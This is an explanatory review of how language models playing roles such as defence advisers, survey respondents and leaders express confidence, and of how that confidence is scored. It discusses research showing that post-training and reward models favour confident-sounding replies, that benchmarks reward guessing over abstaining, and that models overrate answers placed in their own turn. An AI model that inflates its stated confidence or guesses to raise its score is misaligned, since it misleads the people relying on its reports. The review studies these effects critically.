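# Calibration and expressed uncertainty of language-model agents in simulated roles

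## Calibration and role-play: the terms and measures

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, which lets it write a continuation. Researchers and companies now have these models write as somebody else, such as a survey respondent, a medical expert, a fictional character or a head of state. Calibration, an idea from the study of forecasting, is the match between the confidence a forecaster states and how often the forecaster is right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are correct. Calibration applies to role-play when a simulated person claims to be sure of something.

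A language model playing a defence adviser might be told that an American carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan, and write in role that it is 90% sure the vessels will back off if nobody fires. The setting comes from a wargame that Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran with 214 national security experts and, separately, with language models. The 90% is invented for this example. We can ask whether the model is right 90% of the time when it writes 90%, whether such an adviser would be that sure, and whether other advisers would say the same.

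Checking whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies requires the outcomes of many forecasts. One failed forecast at 90% doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. If only six in ten of its 90% forecasts come true, the model is overconfident, whatever role it is playing.

The adviser's own confidence is a separate matter, because real advisers are badly calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) draws on more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true about 57% of the time. They answered the survey quickly, so the figure describes their intuitions and may understate how well calibrated they are in their considered work. A model that imitated these officials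 faithfully would also be right only a little more than half the time when it wrote 90%, so a perfectly calibrated model would imitate them poorly.

If fifty simulated officials all answer 90% where fifty real ones would range from 40% to 95%, the simulation has lost the variation between them, even if 90% is correct. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this kind of loss in opinion surveys. They built 14,000 simulated people, each from the recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Those attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in the real people's answers, compared with 62% in one model's simulated answers and 47% in another's. Suchecki and Florès call this stronger dependence on the attributes over-determination.

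### Personas, respondents and agents

A persona prompt tells a model whom to play, by occupation, demographics, biography or character. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), for instance, the prompt contains a short backstory built from a real survey participant's demographic data and, in one condition, an instruction to adopt that persona and answer directly. A simulated respondent is a model prompted to answer a survey or make a choice as a described person would. Researchers also use the terms "synthetic respondents" and "silicon samples", and "digital twins" when each simulated person stands for one real individual.

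The description of the role can be very thin. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) told each model only that it was a social media user who should stay consistent with past behaviour. Instead of a biography, they supplied between 3 and 72 of a real user's earlier likes and dislikes on a Luxembourgish news site and had the model predict the next one.

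An agent is a model whose outputs affect the situation it has to respond to next. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, the model wrote an assessment of the crisis, forecast the opponent's next action with an explicit confidence level, and then chose a public signal and a private action. A single model can also play several people, as in the Taiwan wargame, where one model wrote the discussion of a whole team of players.

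All these models have been through two stages of training. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, whether overconfident or hesitant. Post-training uses examples and rewards to turn this text predictor into an assistant. Payne describes one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as rewarding responses that human raters judge helpful, harmless and honest. For models that reason at length before answering, developers often reward only correct final answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer.

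A chat template is the fixed format that separates general instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies. The persona prompt usually goes in the general instructions. The character's words appear in the model's replies, where post-training taught the model to respond as an assistant, so "I am not sure" might express the character's uncertainty or the assistant's.

### Four ways to read confidence

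The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of asking. In one, they asked for an answer and a confidence together. In another, they asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and in a third, they showed the model its own answer in a fresh session and asked how likely it was to be correct. With the first method, models of that time, including GPT-4, mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

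Those models are long out of date, but one reason for caution applies to newer models too. A model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do.

The second source is hedges, which are words or phrases that soften a statement. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives "somewhat" and "possibly" as examples. Linguists call expressions that do the reverse, such as "I am sure that", strengtheners. Researchers have to convert words into numbers before they can compare either kind with outcomes. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected hedging expressions with confidence ratings from human annotators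 and built a small program that converts such expressions into ratings.

Converting hedging words to percentages is imprecise because people mean different things by the same word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The paper also notes that speakers hedge out of politeness, and do so more with people of higher status. This is a particular problem for role-play, where a simulated adviser who tells a President that an attack "might" fail may be expressing doubt about the attack or deference to the President. A converter that maps "might" to a fixed percentage cannot distinguish the two.

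Researchers can also bypass what the model writes and look at the probabilities from which it wrote it. If the answer is a single token the reading is direct. Schwager and colleagues had their models answer 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, took the probabilities of those two tokens, and rescaled them to sum to one. For an answer of several tokens, one option that Damani and colleagues tested is the average

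$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $A$ is the set of positions that the answer occupies, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before token $y_t$.

Token probabilities are appealing because they come directly from the model. But they measure how well a word fits its context, which can differ from how likely the claim is to be true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which every word follows naturally from the ones before. Reasoning before the answer distorts the probabilities further. Damani and colleagues observed that the answer is typically already fixed by the time the model writes it out, so the final tokens have probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was good. Many commercial providers also do not release token probabilities.

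The remaining method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count. If $\tilde Y$ is the answer under examination and $\hat Y_1,\dots,\hat Y_M$ are the answers from $M$ further runs, Xiong and colleagues define confidence as the share that agree:

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat Y_i = \tilde Y].$$

If seven of ten runs on the same question give matching answers, the model's estimated confidence in that answer is 0.7. This method doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it requires running the model several times, and free-text answers need a second model to decide which ones mean the same thing.

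Role-play adds the risk of confusing two kinds of agreement. Agreement across repeated runs of one persona measures the model's consistency, while agreement across different personas is a property of the simulated population. Suchecki and Florès tested whether rerunning one persona, such as a "45-year-old nurse from Porto", reproduces the variety among real people who fit the description. They found that the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained.

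*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty from its visible output alone, including stated confidence numbers and repeated sampling. No method performed best across all four models and all four sets of questions.

### Scoring the confidence

Suppose a model gives $N$ answers. Answer $i$ has confidence $q_i$ and outcome $a_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For the adviser's forecast, "right" means that the vessels did back off. For a simulated respondent, it usually means that the real person gave that answer. Schwager and colleagues argue that an observed choice is only one draw from the choices a person could plausibly have made. The same user may like a comment one day and ignore a similar one the next. Even an ideal simulation would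 then be wrong some of the time, and its confidence should reflect this.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_K$ of similar confidence, usually ten bands of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\,\bigr|.$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_k)$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $\mathrm{conf}(B_k)$ is the average confidence. The absolute value doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so it helps to compare mean confidence with accuracy as well. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), model agents with assigned roles judged statements, and their mean confidence exceeded their accuracy in all four scenarios.

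The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - a_i)^2.$$

A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. The NATO officials averaged 0.280, so the typical participant would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The Brier score has a property that makes it hard to game. It is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster optimises it, in expectation, by reporting the true probability. Say an answer is right with probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-q)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $q^2$. The expected penalty is

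$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only $(q-p)^2$ depends on the forecaster's stated probability, $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $q=p$. The remaining term, $p(1-p)$, comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the distance $|q-a|$, its expectation would be $p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p + q(1-2p)$, a straight line in $q$. For any $p$ above one half, the line slopes downward, so the best report is 100%, even for a forecaster who is only 60% sure. Properness also makes the Brier score usable as part of a training reward, as Damani and colleagues use it.

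A small calculation shows how the two measures behave. A model gives 100 answers, states 90% for each, and gets 60 right. All the answers fall into one group, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |0.60 - 0.90| = 0.30,$$

$$\mathrm{Brier} = 0.6\,(0.1)^2 + 0.4\,(0.9)^2 = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.$$

If the model instead states 60% confidence for every answer, ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score drops to $0.6\,(0.4)^2 + 0.4\,(0.6)^2 = 0.24$. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone identify the 40 wrong answers.

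What it lacks is discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}}).$$

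A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a value of 1 means perfect separation. Suppose the model instead states 80% confidence for 50 of its answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 are right. It still gets 60 right and its ECE is still 0, but its stated confidence now helps show which answers are more likely to be right.

| Confidence stated for the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
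|---|---|---|---|
| 90% throughout | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% throughout | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for half, 40% for half | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The Brier score reflects both improvements in the table, but ECE reflects only the first, so there is good reason to distrust a low ECE reported alone.

Confidence can rank answers well even when every number is too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes roughly this pattern in agents whose stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking. A correction fitted afterwards can fix such numbers, but if an agent reports 60% confidence in every answer, no correction to that figure can identify the wrong ones.

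In the Luxembourgish study, the larger of the two open models had both faults before any training on the task. It predicted 54% of likes and dislikes correctly, with an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.29. Its average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. A crude rule that used each user's past share of likes as the probability of another like got 59% right, with an ECE of 0.06.

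All of these scores compare confidence with outcomes, so they measure the model's accuracy, not how realistically it plays the adviser. Judging realism requires comparing the model's calibration with that of real advisers, and the two standards can conflict. A simulated official who matched the NATO sample at 90% confidence would show a gap of 33 percentage points there, slightly worse than the overconfident model in the table.

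## The view that training makes models overconfident in every role

On this view, the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant also makes it overconfident, whatever role it plays afterwards. A persona prompt changes the text the model reads but not its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a simulated defence adviser and a simulated nurse should both be overconfident. If this is right, richer character descriptions won't help much, and researchers who want calibrated characters should work on how companies train assistants.

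### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and compared the probability it gave each option with how often that option was right. The two matched closely in the pretrained model but much less closely after post-training.

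Nobody sets out to make a pretrained model calibrated, so its calibration needs an explanation. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, trace it to the way pretraining scores a model, which is by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions the model puts 70% on its preferred answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time. With only two possible answers, the average penalty for putting probability $q$ on the preferred one is

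$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

This comes to 0.696 at $q=0.7$ and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at $q=0.6$. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule, so training that keeps reducing it should push the model towards 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They assume that pretraining finds these adjustments, and support this assumption with partial proofs and a large experiment.

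The experiment measured a model's confidence by drawing 50 answers to each question and taking the share of the most common one. It covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer. Nearly all the pretrained models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

Results from one family of models suggest that preference training is the part of post-training that harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a pretrained Mistral model with two models built from it. One was trained further on example answers only, with the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining. The other also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preference-trained model was badly miscalibrated, while the model trained only on examples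 stayed closer to the original's calibration. The evidence covers only one family, but it fits the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration once training stops using a proper scoring rule such as the logarithmic penalty.

Assistants also differ from pretrained models in their format, since they reply inside a chat template. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They took six open-weight models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) and ran each one on MMLU in three versions: pretrained, post-trained but prompted as plain text, and post-trained inside its chat template. Averaged over the six, the results were:

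| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

On average, post-training made the models somewhat more accurate but tripled their expected calibration error (ECE). The chat template added slightly more error, so a researcher who removes it to get a better-calibrated character fixes only a small part of the problem. The increase varied widely between models, with ECE rising from 0.06 to 0.11 in the larger Llama and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smaller Gemma.

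A counterexample also comes from models that answer questions about images. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared such models before and after fine-tuning and found that calibration improved on more test sets than it worsened on.

The results above concern probabilities that researchers read off the model or estimate by sampling. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the pretrained models to write a percentage instead, the models' average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the post-trained models in chat format. These errors are large partly because the models had to rate all four options, three of which are wrong. A model that wrote 90% for every option would score 0.65. Post-training still made calibration worse, but the pretrained models were already poor at stating their confidence. When a simulated adviser wrongly states "90%", the model might therefore have written a bad number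 even without post-training.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) confirmed that reinforcement learning from human feedback worsened the calibration of a Llama 2 model's probabilities. But they also found that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could often state a better-calibrated confidence than the one implied by how frequently they repeated an answer. On trivia questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.078 when confidence was inferred from repetition and 0.024 when the model stated it. On questions built around common misconceptions, the error fell from 0.445 to 0.350, which is still very bad. Post-training can evidently damage a model's probabilities more than its stated confidence, so a claim that a model is overconfident needs to specify which of these was measured.

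### Rewards for sounding sure

Why would training on preferences make a model overconfident? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and answer B earns it with probability 0.4. A model that gives A in a share $s$ of its replies earns, on average,

$$0.6s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,$$

which is highest at $s=1$. Reward therefore pushes the model to give A every time, where the logarithmic penalty would have held it at 60%. Anyone who then measures confidence by repeated sampling will read 100% for an answer that is right six times in ten. Tian and colleagues describe the same tendency: reinforcement learning moves probability onto the most preferred answers and away from the relative frequencies of the possible ones.

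That accounts for the model's probabilities but not for the confidence it states. The relevant evidence on stated confidence comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Developers usually cannot have people rate every reply during training, so they first train a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to rate replies. Leng and colleagues took pairs of better and worse replies from a standard test of reward models and attached random confidence scores to them. In one condition, they compared two copies of the same reply, one with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was the worse one of its original pair. When the worse reply had the high score and the better reply had the low one, the reward models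 picked the worse reply much more often than they did without the scores.

The assistants showed the pattern that such rewards would produce. On a set of common-sense questions, models trained only on examples gave confidence scores across much of the scale from 0 to 10. After reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, the scores clustered at the top.

Leng and colleagues then corrected the reward model so that it rewarded high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. A Llama 3 model trained with it had an ECE 6.44 percentage points lower on grade-school mathematics than one trained in the usual way, with no loss of accuracy. This suggests that the reward model's bias is a cause of the overconfidence.

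It is less clear whether human raters share the bias, because these experiments tested only reward models. The comparisons that reward models learn from rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the preference for high scores must have come from something more general. The obvious candidate is that raters prefer confident prose, though nothing in Leng and colleagues' data shows this directly. Such a preference would also matter most for role-play, where characters usually express confidence through how they speak rather than with a number.

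### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The most general argument for the view concerns how developers score models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start with pretraining, which they argue must leave a model with some false beliefs, or more exactly with a tendency to generate some false statements. Their proof turns any language model into a classifier of true and false statements. If there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ plausible errors, the classifier accepts a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. They test it on an even mixture of true statements and random errors, and call its error rate $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model generates errors then satisfies

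$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

For example, no pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a classifier can't tell true dates from false ones for someone the training text never mentions, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is large. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is tiny. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, by an argument about easy improvements much like that of Nakkiran and colleagues. The model must therefore produce errors. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

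A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything it hasn't learned. This would make it miscalibrated in the sense of $\delta$ but truthful, and post-training can teach this behavior. Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't happened because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, and developers who choose between models by their scores will keep the one that guesses.

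Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth used a language model to grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Their proposed repair is to tell the model a confidence threshold $t$ and to charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes

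$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, and a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 3 points on average by answering. It should abstain. With a threshold of zero the formula gives back the ordinary scoring.

Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher depends on how they are scored. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper, compares them on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer added a point and each mistake subtracted one, it would score −51 per hundred questions against −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The comparison also shows that excessive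 guessing isn't a fixed property of assistants, since the abstention rate differed by about fifty percentage points between two small models from the same company.

The argument only partly explains overconfidence in role. It explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why the model then writes 90%. A benchmark that checks only the answer gives full marks to "Paris, though I'm only 40% sure", so something else must raise the stated number. The best-supported cause is the reward models' preference for high confidence. Kalai and colleagues also infer the effect on training from the incentives. They didn't train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results.

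Fiction also complicates this view. Kalai and colleagues say that post-training should stop confident falsehoods except where they are appropriate, such as when a user requests fiction. A character in a novel may be confidently wrong without any fault in the model. A simulated expert in a policy exercise has features of both a fictional character and a source of factual answers, and training gives the model little information about which standard applies.

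### More confidence in the model's own answers

Among the mechanisms that bear on role-play, what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias has the most direct consequences. They showed six models a question and a possible answer, then asked each model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true" when the model judged the answer, a written percentage, and one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

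On MMLU, the models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own, by an average of 15.8 percentage points with the first method, 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. The abstract gives the largest gap as "up to 26%", but some models had larger gaps. With phrases, the gap was 46 points for the larger Qwen3 but only 2.5 for the larger Llama.

The extra confidence depended little on whether the answer was right. Some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when they came from the user and up to 60% when they came from the assistant. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a coherent model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from about 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and from about 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn.

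The same pattern appeared on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and on a version of MMLU without answer choices, though the average gaps were smaller, between 7.5 and 19.6 points. The commercial model GPT-5.2 had gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on MMLU for the three methods.

Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model assumes it had grounds for any answer in its own turn. In the multiple-choice test, the researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The model therefore often had no grounds for the answer, but the answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise the model's confidence.

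A character's lines also appear in the assistant's turn, so it is reasonable to expect the same inflated confidence when the model rates the simulated adviser's forecast. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested factual and mathematical questions without personas, and they leave open whether the bias extends to more subjective tasks.

Their remedy requires no retraining. The researcher copies the model's answer into a user message and asks how likely it is to be correct. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 with the first method, 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with phrases. The post-trained models became almost as well calibrated as the pretrained ones, and sometimes better. Some overconfidence remains, as the totals above 100% show. In a wargame, asking the model to judge the adviser's forecast as somebody else's would give a better estimate of whether the forecast is right, but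 it wouldn't estimate how sure the adviser would be.

### Whether every role inherits the same excess

For the most capable models, the view rests largely on extrapolation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks. The review was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases, but it suggests that developers have not published before-and-after plots like those for GPT-4 since. The detailed evidence comes from open models, most of them small, and from a few commercial ones. The six models in the ownership study differed so much that it would be rash to assign any particular amount of overconfidence to a current frontier model.

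Post-trained models can also be underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues let these models reason step by step, the models were overconfident on competition mathematics but underconfident on grade-school problems. On the easier problems, a model's most common answer was almost always right, but the model didn't give that answer on every run, so its measured confidence was lower than its accuracy.

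Differences in question difficulty can also make one role look more overconfident than another, even when the model treats both alike. If a model states 95% confidence on every question, it is overconfident by 5 points on questions it gets right 90% of the time and by 35 points on those it gets right 60% of the time. A simulated head of state predicting a rival's next move would therefore look far more overconfident than a simulated pharmacist answering routine questions. To test whether a role itself adds to overconfidence, researchers have to keep the questions the same and change only the persona.

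Some evidence suggests that simulated people inherit the effects of post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pretrained models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every pairing, though the average difference was small. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that post-training also makes models worse at reproducing a specified spread of answers, which may help explain why simulated people answer alike.

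Undoing post-training would not by itself produce faithful simulated people, because pretrained models also have failings. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether models get the direction of 141 differences between groups of people right. The pretrained versions got between 53.5% and 69.9% right, while one half of the human sample reproduced 95% of the differences found in the other half. Post-training clearly improved accuracy in one of seven model families and did not clearly change it in the other six.

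None of these studies compared the calibration of pretrained and post-trained models in role, which is the comparison most needed to support the view. In its strict form, the view implies that a model should be equally overconfident on the same questions whether it plays a surgeon, a student or a general. But in experiments that vary the persona, stated confidence changes while accuracy barely does. A defect common to all roles can explain why average confidence is too high, but not why it differs between roles.

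A defender of this view could reply that post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, including the instruction to sound like a surgeon. That may well be true, but it makes the persona part of the explanation and no longer implies that models are equally overconfident in every role. Giving the same personas and questions to the pretrained and post-trained versions of one model would help show how much each stage of training contributes. If the pretrained version also stated higher confidence as the surgeon than as the student, that difference would have to come from the text it learned from.

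## The view that the role's stereotype sets how sure a model sounds

Language models learn from text written by both surgeons and students, who express different degrees of confidence. A model has to learn this difference to predict the text well. When it plays a role, it may therefore express the confidence that its training text associates with that kind of person, regardless of how well the model can answer the question. A simulated general would sound sure of a forecast because generals sound sure in memoirs and interviews, and a simulated student would hedge on a question that the model can answer. This would explain why stated confidence differs between roles on the same questions.

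### How a role could move confidence alone

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) treats a persona as a set of tendencies, such as expressing uncertainty, that are consistent across responses. The paper also describes the persona selection model, a hypothesis from Marks and colleagues that pretraining teaches a model many personas and post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. If this is correct, some of an assistant's overconfidence comes from the Assistant persona, and a prompt that brings out a different persona should also change the model's level of confidence.

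A role can change how sure a model sounds without affecting its accuracy only if stated confidence can change separately from the answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by intervening on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers built a vector by contrasting the activations behind the highest and lowest quarters of stated confidence. Adding the vector while a model rated its confidence raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating, roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention. The model wasn't solving the problem at that point, so the change can't have come from a better or worse attempt at it. This shows that stated confidence can change separately from the answers, but it doesn't show that roles cause such changes.

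Models also rely on stereotypes when they fill in what they don't know about a person. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models drew unsupported conclusions about a user. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted common stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, and every model had a higher rate for the first group. The study used profiles of users and did not test roles for the model to play.

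### Experts, laypeople and a random person

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, ran the main experiments on models' confidence when playing a role. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, given ten at a time. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the hardest came from GPQA, whose questions were written by people who hold or are working towards a PhD.

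To measure accuracy, the researchers told a model that it was an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and had it answer the questions. They asked about confidence in a separate prompt that didn't request answers. That prompt introduced someone called A as, for example, an expert in physics, and asked how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly. Each model also estimated its own score and answered the questions without a persona.

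Xu and colleagues then calculated an overplacement score, which compares the model's overconfidence about the other person with its overconfidence about itself:

$$(\mathrm{conf}_{\text{other}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{other}}) - (\mathrm{conf}_{\text{self}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{self}}).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{other}}$ is the model's own accuracy when it answers in the role. On the GPQA physics questions, GPT-4o predicted that it would get 57.8% right without a persona and got 41.1%, a gap of 16.7 points. Xu and colleagues report the persona results only in charts, so the persona figures in this example are invented. If the model predicts that an expert would get 80% right, and its accuracy in the role is again 41.1%, the gap is 38.9 points and the score is $38.9 - 16.7 = 22.2$. If it predicts that a layman would get 30% right, with the same accuracy in the role, the score is $-11.1 -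 16.7 = -27.8$.

When accuracy doesn't change with the role, the two accuracy terms cancel and the score is the difference between the two estimates, here $80 - 57.8 = 22.2$. The name "overplacement" can mislead, because psychologists usually use it when people rank themselves too high compared with others, while a positive score here means that the model ranks the other person too high.

All three models had clearly positive scores for experts and negative ones for laymen. For the randomly chosen person, GPT-4o and Llama had negative scores, while Claude's estimates were fairly balanced. Accuracy in physics stayed about the same across the roles.

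This result supports the stereotype view less strongly than it appears to, because of how the confidence question was worded. A real physics expert would answer more of these questions correctly than a layman, so a higher estimate for the expert is a sensible answer about A. It is an error only when compared with how well the model can do while playing the expert. Changing "you" to "A" may also shift the estimates, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found models less confident in answers that weren't their own. That couldn't explain the difference between experts and laymen, since both prompts were about A, but it could affect any comparison with the model's estimate of itself.

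The mismatch matters to people running simulations even if the model's estimates are sensible, because a simulated defence adviser may sound as confident as a real one while being only as accurate as the model.

### Race, gender and age

Xu and colleagues also gave the models personas that each combined one of four races, one of three genders and one of four age groups. This time, the confidence prompt used "you", so the model estimated its own score while in role. Llama and Claude were more underconfident as women than as men. They were also more underconfident as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people in between. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied with gender or age. Accuracy again changed very little.

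The paper's results on race are too inconsistent to use. Its introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others, but its results section reports that Llama was more underconfident in Asian roles, and its conclusion lists Asian personas among the underconfident ones.

Llama and Claude were underconfident in every demographic group, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training makes every role overconfident. Some of this underconfidence may come from the method. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that asking for confidence without answers can produce it on easier questions.

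Small differences between simulated groups, such as a few points between age groups, could also be noise, so they are weak evidence of a stereotype. Each estimate covers ten questions, so a set of 100 questions yields ten estimates. With no persona, GPT-4o's average estimate for GPQA chemistry rose from 51.1% to 56.1% when Xu and colleagues shuffled the questions. It was 60.0% when they kept the original order but used batches of five. Accuracy stayed between 36% and 39% throughout.

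Demographic details had no consistent effect in an experiment on how opinions change either. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared simulated people's opinions with those of the real participants they represented. Leaving out demographic data made one model, Qwen3-32B, less faithful, but leaving out personality traits as well made it more faithful again. The experiment measured opinions, not confidence, so it doesn't directly contradict Xu and colleagues.

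### Personality and confidence

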